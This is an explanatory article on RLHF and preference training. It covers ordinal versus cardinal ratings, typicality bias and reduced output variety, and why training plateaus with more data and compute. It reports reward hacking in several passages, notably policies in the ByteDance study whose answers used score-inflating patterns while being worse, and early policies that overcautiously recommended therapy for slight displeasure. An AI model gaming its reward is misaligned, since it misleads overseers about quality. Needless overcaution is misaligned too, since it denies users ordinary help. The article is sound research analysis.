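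As one remedy, Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters to record a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In this example, raters would then record a winner only when one answer is right and the other wrong, and backtracking would win 73% of those comparisons. This works when success is close to all-or-nothing, but it would discard useful detail when raters compare essays. Developers could also tell raters not to penalise backtracking, or show them only the final answer, but they would need to know in advance which behaviour to protect.

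The paper has no corresponding experiment on tone or safety, and safety may be a less favourable case than the paper suggests. A rare dangerous answer can matter more than hundreds of small improvements elsewhere, but a simple comparison counts avoiding that answer as one win, the same as each small improvement.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes a worst case, showing that the loss is large for an objective constructed to exploit the training method's weakness. In the simplified version, a tenth of the questions account for nearly all the value that choosing a good strategy could add. A developer whose questions matter about equally would probably lose much less.

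The loss also depends on the model's inability to tell questions apart. If the model in the three-question example could recognise question 3, it would use B there and A on the other two, for a total of 3. This is better than C's 2.7, and comparisons alone would be enough to find it. The general form of the theorem limits the guaranteed loss to the smaller of √m and

|Q| / (√(|Q| · (log|Φ| + |Z|)) + |Z|)

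apart from constants. |Q| is the number of questions, |Z| the number of categories and |Φ| the number of ways the model could learn to sort questions into categories. If there is a category for every question, this expression is below 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees a substantial loss.

The proof assigns questions to the groups at random, so nothing in a question indicates which strategy suits it. Real questions usually contain clues. For example, a request for medical advice looks different from a request for a poem. The assumption is more realistic for backtracking, because a model often can't predict before it starts a problem whether it will make a mistake.

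This account also assumes a fixed set of strategies. If training can create new ones, the best achievable model changes and the theorem no longer describes the whole process.

Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem can't predict when a model will plateau or at what level. It compares the trained model with the best possible model, not with the model before training, so a model could improve greatly and still fall far short of the best possible one. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons from the start, and calculating the loss would require counting the strategies in a real model, which nobody knows how to do.

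### Adding a few scores

The missing information is cardinal, meaning how much better one answer is than another. Zhao and colleagues point out that a modest number of cardinal scores can keep the loss within a constant factor, however many strategies there are. For m strategies, the number of scores needed grows only with log² m, the square of the logarithm of m.

This result comes from *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019), which studies elections in which the organiser already has every voter's full ranking. The organiser asks each voter how much they value their favourite option, then searches down their ranking for the last option worth at least a certain fraction of that value. Halving the range with each question locates this point among 100 options in about seven questions. The organiser repeats the search for several fractions, uses the answers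 to estimate the values of the options in between, and picks the option with the highest estimated total value across all voters.

The method doesn't need precise answers. Its guarantee still holds, with a worse constant, if each reported value is within a fixed factor of the true one, such as between half and double. Voters can also answer yes-or-no questions about whether one option is at least a certain number of times as good as another, if each voter's values add up to the same total.

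The number of scores is small only compared with the number of strategies. With base-2 logarithms, log² m is about 44 for 100 strategies and 177 for 10,000, before multiplying by a constant. These counts are per voter, which in this analogy means per question. A developer would presumably score a sample of questions and rely on a reward model to generalise, a step the theorem doesn't cover. Amanatidis and colleagues also assume a single winner, and Zhao and colleagues give no separate proof for models that use different strategies for different questions.

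### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reach a related conclusion with a simpler proof. In the proof, two models differ on only two prompts, and each model gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would produce identical comparisons, so any training method that relies on comparisons must select the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model. The proof shows that a mistake is unavoidable but not how serious it is.

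Whitfill and Slocum then tried to collect the missing information. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 judgements on pairs of answers, stating the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. One labeller offered 6.34 to replace an error message with a full answer about data structures, and another judgement put a slightly more formal explanation of the nuclear family at 0.13. The reward model learns these amounts by minimising

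(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

where w is the stated amount. Most of the experiments used a version of direct preference optimisation that applies the same idea.

In the most direct test, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, and also judged each prompt separately. Training on stated amounts (cardinal scores) clearly helped, but training on simple choices was usually enough. In 401 trials, training on stated amounts selected a model the labeller liked at least as much as the alternative 90% of the time, compared with 83% for simple choices. The two methods selected different models in only 48 trials, where the figures were 92% and 33%.

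A second experiment treated an existing reward model's scores as the true values. Training on the exact differences between scores achieved 50% higher average reward than the ordinary method, which trains only on which answer scored higher. It was also further ahead after 2,000 steps than the ordinary method was after more than 14,000. These results measure the potential benefit when scores contain no human error.

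With the labellers' own data, the benefit was smaller.

| Measure | Training on choices | Training on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, because training on amounts lowered accuracy on style and raised it somewhat on substance. But both methods were close to chance overall, and the second method's accuracy ranged from 34% to 65% depending on the strength of the KL penalty, so differences of two to four points are weak evidence. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, as expected if the amounts mainly changed the model's priorities.

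### Can people give reliable scores?

Developers have traditionally avoided asking people for scores because people find it easier to choose between responses. *PrefPO* (2026), a paper on improving prompts, says the core insight behind RLHF is that comparisons are more reliable than scores. Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that 100-point ratings were inconsistent supports this view. But *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) cites evidence that reward models can learn more from numerical ratings than from binary choices.

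Asking raters how much money an improvement is worth reduces the effect of harsh raters, as asking them to choose does. Money is also a familiar scale, and Whitfill and Slocum's labellers said that naming an amount added only about 6–10% to the time each judgement took.

Their evidence on reliability is limited, however. On a small shared set of examples, labellers agreed about 67% of the time, but it is unclear whether the figure refers to their choices or to the amounts, which involved no real money. Each training example came from one labeller, and the researchers rescaled each labeller's amounts to have the same spread. This stops a generous labeller from dominating, but it assumes that everyone's examples were equally important on average. If one labeller happened to see more dangerous medical errors, the rescaling would understate the importance of those errors.

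Random errors in the amounts may not change which improvement a labeller puts first. If correcting a medical error is worth 100 and two improvements in style are worth 0.2 each, a labeller could misjudge every amount by a factor of ten and still put the medical error first. But a labeller who doesn't notice the error will offer nothing to correct it. Cardinal scores show how much labellers care about the differences they see, so the scores can't correct a shared blind spot or a shared liking for confident prose.

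Developers may also be able to infer the strength of a preference without asking for a number. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as how quickly a rater decides. It ranks each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. Ranking each rater's comparisons separately prevents a naturally quick person from seeming to have stronger preferences. In simulations, the method matched a standard reward model with 61–83% as much data. The simulated response times were generated to depend on preference strength, so real ones may be less informative.

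Comparisons can also reveal these trade-offs if each one covers several questions. In the earlier example, a rater could compare A's answers to all three questions with C's and choose the better set. C would win if the rater judged the totals correctly, and nobody would have to assign a numerical score. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers did something similar when they compared models that differed on three prompts. But the task grows quickly with the number of questions, and Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two complete chat models.

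## Do models trained on ratings become more alike and more ordinary?

A rater compares two answers to one prompt and doesn't see the answers the model gives other users. A model that tells every user the same good joke could therefore win every comparison, even though it would disappoint anyone who asked for ten jokes. Ratings like these give a developer no direct reason to preserve variety.

Critics of RLHF often treat three claims as one. The first is that a single model's answers to a prompt vary less after training. Researchers test this by sampling many answers from the model at each stage of training and measuring how similar they are. The second is that different developers' models become more alike, and testing this requires comparing answers across models. The third is that answers become more familiar. Researchers can measure familiarity by calculating how probable an answer is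 under a base model, which has learned only to continue text.

Models can become more repetitive, more alike or more ordinary, and any of these can happen without the others. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma overuses the name Elara for fictional characters while some other models overuse Elias, so these models are repetitive in different ways. A model trained on one eccentric art director's ratings might also produce work that varies very little but is still unfamiliar.

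### A slight taste for the familiar

Suppose a starting model can produce five equally funny jokes about coffee. It produces the most familiar one 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. Raters choose the familiar joke over any other 55% of the time, so it scores 0.20 higher. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the familiar joke's odds against each of the others by exp(0.20/β).

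| β | Odds multiplied by | How often the policy tells the familiar joke | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 40% | 25% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 45% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 83% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 97% | 95% |

Users still get a joke as funny as before, so the quality of a single answer hasn't fallen. If raters had split evenly, all five scores would be equal and the policy would produce the jokes in their original proportions.

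The last column also applies to two developers' models if both start with the same proportions and train on ratings from people with the same taste. A shared taste for the familiar can therefore produce all three effects at once.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind *Diverging Preferences*) named this taste typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding that annotators tend to favour answers that are more probable under a base model, even among answers matched on correctness. The bias therefore can't be explained by typical answers being right more often. But a well-organised answer may be both clearer and more probable, so part of the bias could be a preference for quality.

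One way to represent the bias is to add α · log π₀(y) to an answer's score, where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and α is the strength of the bias. For equally good answers, the best policy is then

π(y) = π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) / Z

With α = β = 0.1, training squares the starting probabilities and rescales them, so the familiar joke's share rises from 40% to 64%. For this to happen, raters would need to prefer it to each of the other jokes only 52% of the time.

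A mistake in the reward model can have the same effect. If it scores one of the five jokes 0.20 too high, the policy narrows towards that joke, even if raters don't like it best. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. They found that reward models' scores correlated less well with average human ratings among answers of similar quality, and argue that these models overvalue one of several equally good answers. Some of the decline is a statistical effect. When people rate a group of answers almost equally, there is little real difference for the scores to match, so the correlation falls even if the reward model is no less accurate.

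The most direct evidence for the first claim comes from comparing a model at different stages of training. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF reduced the diversity of a model's outputs relative to supervised fine-tuning. Chaudhari and colleagues likewise describe RLHF models' outputs as skewed towards the more likely answers.

### Metaphors about time

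Jiang and colleagues measured variety on a larger scale, but only in finished models. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers per prompt from each model. They used another model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings. This similarity is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

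In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Some matched word for word. For example, two models asked for a self-help motto both began with "Empower Your Journey". Both were Qwen models from the same developer, though, so this example is weak evidence of convergence between companies.

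*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures lack a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues give a reference similarity of 0.1–0.2, but it comes from answers to unrelated prompts, and they acknowledge that it isn't a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and 20–32% were above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of all same-prompt pairs were above 0.8.

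The models do repeat ideas, but much of their measured similarity comes from answering the same question in a similar style. The lowest average similarity scores between models are about the same as the typical score for two different ideas.

Jiang and colleagues used metaphors about time as their leading example. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave a similar prompt to 15 newer models, 81% of the answers compared time to a river, as did 90% of answers from 43 of the models in the original study. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have been comparing it to a river since Heraclitus. A model that faithfully reproduced human habits might also usually choose the river.

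Neither team had a human comparison that could settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowdworkers but suspected that AI models had written most of the submissions.

Jiang and colleagues also measured convergence more directly. They pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them, which averaged about eight. The count would be one if each model kept entirely to its own ideas, and about 22, as Schaeffer and colleagues calculated, if the models' answers were indistinguishable. An average of eight therefore means that the models overlap but remain partly distinguishable.

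None of these measurements shows that ratings caused the overlap. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and list pretraining data, alignment and contamination with other models' outputs among the possibilities. Researchers could separate these possibilities by measuring the similarity between several developers' models before and after preference training.

### More than one acceptable answer

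Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A side-by-side comparison forces a rater to choose one date even if both seem acceptable.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let participants accept more than one answer instead of forcing a choice. Twenty Malaysian participants read questions about subjects such as religion, language and work, each with three answers from AI models, and marked every answer as acceptable or not. Three participants judged the answers to each of the 107 questions. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. Individual participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases.

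Chua and colleagues suggest that the extra answers reflect different cultural perspectives, and some of the participants' written reasons support this. The 79% figure shows that acceptable alternatives are common, but it does not show why. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each judgement were random and independent with that chance of acceptance, two or more answers would still get majority approval on 80% of questions.

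Chua and colleagues warn that keeping only the most widely accepted answer would discard these alternatives. They didn't train a model, and RLHF need not discard them, because answers with equal scores keep their original proportions, and the top answers tied on 41% of the questions. The alternatives are at greater risk when raters must choose between two acceptable answers and slightly prefer one, because training can amplify that preference, as it did with the coffee jokes.

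### Where expert and general readers disagree

The taste that training amplifies depends on who supplies the ratings. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had three AI models and writers with master's degrees in creative writing write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Then 28 expert readers, drawn from the same pool as the writers, and 516 college-educated general readers compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which.

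In one condition, the models received the same written instructions as the human writers. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works before asking it to write. The paper gives most results as odds ratios, which the table converts to the share of comparisons the AI passage won.

| AI passage | Question | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Better writing | 27% | 57% |
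| Instructions only | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Better writing | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The two groups had opposite preferences on writing quality when the models were given only instructions. If every reader had contributed the same number of ratings to a single pool, these AI passages would have won about 56% of comparisons, even though the experts strongly disliked them. A reward model trained on that pool would favour the prose that the experts rejected.

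Experts were especially likely to reject passages that an automatic detector identified as AI writing, and the density of clichés explained about 16% of this effect. General readers did not mark such passages down, and they agreed with one another very little. Their agreement on writing quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most general readers therefore only slightly preferred the AI prose, but even a slight preference shows up reliably when many ratings are pooled.

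The experts' choices aren't a neutral measure of quality either. They also wrote the human passages, and although nobody judged their own work, they may have favoured the kind of writing that their courses teach. The models that received only instructions were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models have since superseded all three.

Fine-tuning on an author's books led both general readers and experts to prefer the AI passages to human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not compare the fine-tuned passages directly with the other AI passages, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate from how each did against human writing: general readers would prefer the fine-tuned passages about 63% of the time, and experts about 79%.

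General readers could therefore have steered a model towards writing that experts also liked, if the model had produced such writing for them to compare. Here, the answers available to compare may have limited the model more than the readers' taste did.

### The look of AI images

Image generators have a recognisable default style, with glossy skin, bright colours and blurred backgrounds. Krea, which makes image-generation tools, partly blamed this look on pooled ratings in notes published in 2025 with a model designed to avoid it. The notes, quoted in the blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), give the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who prefers minimalist drawings. Either user's ratings could train a model to excel at the style that user likes, but merging the two sets produces a preference too weak to satisfy either.

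If the two users' choices cancel out, the styles get equal scores and training leaves both as common as before. This explains why neither user's favourite improves, but not why the model would start producing a glossy blend. A blend becomes more common only if it beats enough of the other images in the comparisons, as with the medium-length answers that suited the median rater.

Krea's notes also describe a cause other than the pooled ratings. Developers often select training images with LAION Aesthetics, a model that predicts how attractive an image is. Krea found it highly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. Companies that filter their data with this model could end up with similar styles before they collect any ratings.

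*Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) describes how the company handled this in a later model. The company removed images for low quality only when their scores were extremely poor, because a photograph may be blurry on purpose. It also removed AI-generated pictures, because it had found that even a small proportion biased the results. For the final round of preference ratings, it used only in-house annotators who knew the model's quirks.

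Lee and colleagues' clearest evidence that rewards can narrow a model's output comes from a language model that expands users' short prompts into detailed descriptions. They trained it with rewards for image quality and for following the user's request. They found that such a model can settle on a single safe, high-scoring "house style", so they added a reward for visual differences between images made from the same prompt. When they reduced the weight of this reward too far, the variety quickly collapsed.

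Lee and colleagues give no measurements of the collapse, and their report presents a commercial product. But changing the weight of one reward within the same system tests the cause more directly than comparing finished models. According to the report, Krea 2 ranks among the top ten image generators on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so protecting variety does not seem to have made it much less popular.

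### Getting variety back

A model that usually tells the same joke may still be able to produce others. Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling, a method for getting these other jokes without further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Repeating one joke five times would be a poor response, so even a model that strongly favours typical responses has to produce some alternatives.

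In Verbalized Sampling, asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking a model for all the answers it could give, on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked for all of them and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a smaller Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. Adding a request for probabilities to the simpler prompt made little difference for Llama and lowered GPT-4o's coverage to 87%.

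Rewording a request for a single answer also helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. However, they could classify fewer answers, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

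Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that favours rare but high-quality answers when selecting training examples, and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

These remedies rely on variety the model already has, but sameness can also come from earlier training. If most internet text about time mentions rivers, most of a base model's text about time will too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave models less or more varied than the examples they learn to imitate, depending on the model and the data. Even the fixed template that marks where a user's message ends and the reply begins can reduce variety, according to research cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*.

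### When narrower answers are a problem

Less variety is often an improvement. If a question has one correct answer, a model should give it every time, and a model that varies too much produces random and unhelpful replies. Even in creative work, quality can rise as variety falls. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

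Lost variety can also slow further training, because raters can improve a model only by choosing between answers that differ. The earlier calculation, in which raters were right 60% of the time and average quality rose by 0.11 standard deviations per round, assumed that new answers varied as much as the old ones. If the spread in quality instead shrinks by 10% each round, the total gain is

0.11 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.11 / 0.1 = 1.1

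standard deviations, measured on the original spread. However many rounds follow, the model never improves by more than it would have in ten rounds at full variety. The raters are right 60% of the time throughout, so their judgement doesn't cause this ceiling. A developer could raise it by including answers from other models in the comparisons or by rewarding variety during training, as Krea did.

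## Does preference training level off as data and compute grow?

Researchers have scaled up preference training by collecting more ratings, adding prompts, training for longer, and enlarging the reward model or the policy. Quality often rose quickly and then levelled off. The raters' limits don't necessarily explain this plateau, since one of the best-known experiments used no human ratings, and another measured the plateau on tasks where the reward depended on correct answers.

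### A reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as a developer optimises harder against a reward model. Tracking quality throughout training would have taken too many human ratings, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

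They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so that d measures how far optimisation has gone. The gain in gold score then followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

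reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to each experiment. A larger a means a faster rise at the start, and a larger b means the proxy's errors do more damage as optimisation continues. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1).

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2.

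| Answers sampled | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The average proxy score of the chosen answer rises throughout the table, but the gold score peaks at about 1,400 answers. In reinforcement learning, the gain also rises and then falls. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, it peaks at 1.48 at a distance d of 7.4, falls to 0.91 at twice that distance and reaches zero at a distance of 20.

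Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so true quality declined less under heavy optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

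Skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods in the direct preference optimisation family, using GPT-4's choices to measure true quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias added the amount of preference data to the formula. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and their law explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

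All of these curves measure errors in the proxy, not a limit in human judgment. The gold model's score defines quality, so its score cannot be wrong, and it can rank any two answers, however similar. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because real raters may also choose answers that only appear to be what they want. A ceiling set by human raters could be above or below the peak of such a curve.

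The reinforcement-learning formula also gives an estimate of how much a developer gains from stopping to collect new ratings. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the gain becomes

d · (a − b · log(d/k))

In the example above, a policy that covers a distance of 14.8 in a single round gains 0.91. If it covers the same distance in two rounds, it gains 2.96, because each round ends at its own peak. But this calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, so the tenth reward model would have to rank the newest answers as well as the first ranked the oldest. The assumption fails if raters find better answers harder to tell apart, and only an experiment with real raters can test it.

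### New ratings on better answers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with models of up to 52 billion parameters and choose between two replies at each turn. The researchers trained new reward models and policies roughly every week, then had the crowdworkers talk with the new policies.

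To check for overoptimisation, the researchers split their ratings in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the reward models and scored its answers with both. The two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were less prone to this divergence. The test can miss errors that both reward models make, but the crowdworkers' own choices also showed less improvement than the reward scores predicted.

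Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns at high scores, partly because reward models were less accurate when both answers in a pair were good. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between answers from the earliest models. Its accuracy fell to 70% when the answers were the best of several samples and to 67% when they came from the repeatedly trained policies.

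The researchers offer three explanations for the lower accuracy on good answers. Telling sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, the dataset contains fewer excellent answers to learn from, and two excellent answers tend to be closer in quality. The last explanation could be enough by itself. If every pair had the same difference in score, the Bradley–Terry formula would give the higher-scored answer a 74% chance of being preferred for a difference of 1.05, and 67% for a difference of 0.71. Equally careful raters would therefore agree less often if the answers were a third closer in score.

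New ratings raised the plateau. In a controlled comparison, one policy learned from about 44,000 ratings of early models' answers. Another learned from a set of the same size, split equally among answers from early models, best-of-several samples and the repeatedly trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. With the number of ratings held equal, the improvement came from rating better answers. This supports overoptimisation as a cause of the earlier plateau, but a single comparison can't show how many further rounds would have helped.

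The researchers also hired professional writers to compose helpful replies, and crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. The model had therefore exceeded at least one human standard, although Bai and colleagues warn that this result may not hold for real-world tasks.

More ratings of the same kind would not have fixed one problem in this project. Early policies overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure. The researchers had asked crowdworkers who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour to choose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. The ratings therefore taught the model what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Raters might well have recognised such an answer, but the procedure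 rarely gave them the chance. The researchers partly solved this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask raters to choose the best reply instead.

### A plateau on questions with correct answers

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models to see which parts of RLHF benefit from more computation. Their policies had from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. The reward model learned from preferences between answers for chat, and from labels for whether each answer was correct for mathematics and code.

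During training on more than 200,000 prompts, a policy's results on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly at first and then hardly changed, while the reward kept rising. Having the policy write more answers to each prompt also helped less and less. The table gives average scores on five tests after training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm. The average before this training was 50.7.

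| Answers per prompt | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

With the smaller reward model, quadrupling the number of answers added 0.7 points. With the larger one it added only 0.1.

The limits of human raters can't explain the plateau in mathematics and coding, because no rater had to decide which solution looked better. Even with perfect correctness labels, the reward came from a model that predicted whether each answer was correct instead of checking it directly, so the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes. Hou and colleagues suspect that these mistakes caused the plateau, but also mention the training algorithm as a possible cause.

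Their results give some support to the second possibility. When they sampled several answers and used the reward model to choose one, scores on reasoning tests rose much more than when they trained the policy with the same number of samples. So the reward model could still identify better answers than the policy typically gave after training. The comparison favours sampling, though, because sampling uses several times as much computation on every test question.

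Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. A fixed reward model may be less useful to a policy that already makes fewer of the mistakes the reward model can detect. But part of the decline may reflect higher starting scores. If a small policy improved from 50% to 54.4% and a large one from 80% to 81.9%, the large policy would have removed a greater share of its errors (9.5%, compared with 8.8%) despite its smaller gain. Gao and colleagues had also found that a larger policy gained less from the same reward model, though it reached its peak at almost the same distance from its starting point.

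Human raters may matter more for the chat results. On AlignBench, a test of chat quality, the smaller reward model led to better policies than the larger one, and performance fell when policies generated 16 answers per prompt. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model learned noise in the preference data, but they did not test this.

The reward model had not reached a limit of its own in mathematics. In a separate experiment with 11,000 questions, its ability to choose correct solutions improved almost linearly as the researchers added questions to its training data. New questions helped more than extra solutions to the same ones. Improving the reward model could therefore have moved the plateau, but the researchers did not train a policy with these better versions.

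### Five million more prompts

Adding prompts to policy training does not add human ratings, because the same reward model scores the new answers. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added five million new prompts to an original set of one million. The policy's overall test score was 37.7 both with and without the new prompts. During the longer run, the score peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined.

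The reward model compared the policy's answer to each new prompt with a reference answer. About 90% of the prompts scored above 0.5, which meant that the model rated the policy's answer higher. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. These cases were most frequent and severe among the highest-scoring answers.

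The people who read these answers could see what was wrong with them, so the plateau is a clear case of overoptimisation.

Shen and colleagues kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects, because these prompts were harder for the policy and gave it less opportunity to exploit the reward model. They also started training with code and mathematics, where the reward could be based on tests or known answers, and added other subjects later.

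| Policy and test | Original training | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 billion parameters, first test set | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| About 150 billion parameters, first test set | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| About 25 billion parameters, harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| About 150 billion parameters, harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| About 150 billion parameters, human evaluation | 64.4 | 67.6 |

The gains are modest, but they appear at both model sizes and in the human evaluation. In an experiment on the smaller policy that changed only the prompts, performance levelled off after about 2,000 steps with the original prompts but kept improving until about 4,000 with the selected ones. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% removed some of the benefit. Adding all five million had left the overall score unchanged, so the extra prompts were harmful only in comparison with the best selection.

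How long a policy kept improving also depended on where its reward came from.

| Source of the reward | When test scores stopped improving |
|---|---|
| Automatic check, such as running code | Still improving at the end of training |
| Comparison with a known correct answer | About step 2,800 |
| Comparison with the best of several earlier answers, as a reward model ranked them | About step 2,100, followed by a decline |

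This ordering would be expected if rewards that are easier to exploit fail sooner. The comparison wasn't controlled, though, because each source was used for different tasks, and creative writing may level off earlier than programming for other reasons. The policy's answers also became steadily less varied during training, which may have slowed progress even where the reward was accurate.

### Fifteen million votes

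In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) scaled up the human preference data. They built about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and treated the answer with the higher net vote as preferred. They then trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested how well each predicted the preferred answer in other datasets.

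| What the reward model had to recognise | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with deliberate flaws, such as inserted errors or a change of subject | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Correct answers in mathematics, code and general knowledge | No improvement | Improved on some tests | Improved on all tests |
| Answers that people or GPT-4 had liked better | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

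The first two rows are evidence against an early ceiling on what models can learn from ratings. The largest reward model kept getting better at finding errors as it trained on more ordinary forum votes, up to the full 15 million pairs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model plateaued on every test of knowledge, so researchers who tested only that model might have blamed the votes rather than the model's size. However, the voters on these forums may be unusually good raters, since many know the subject and some may have tried a solution before voting for it.

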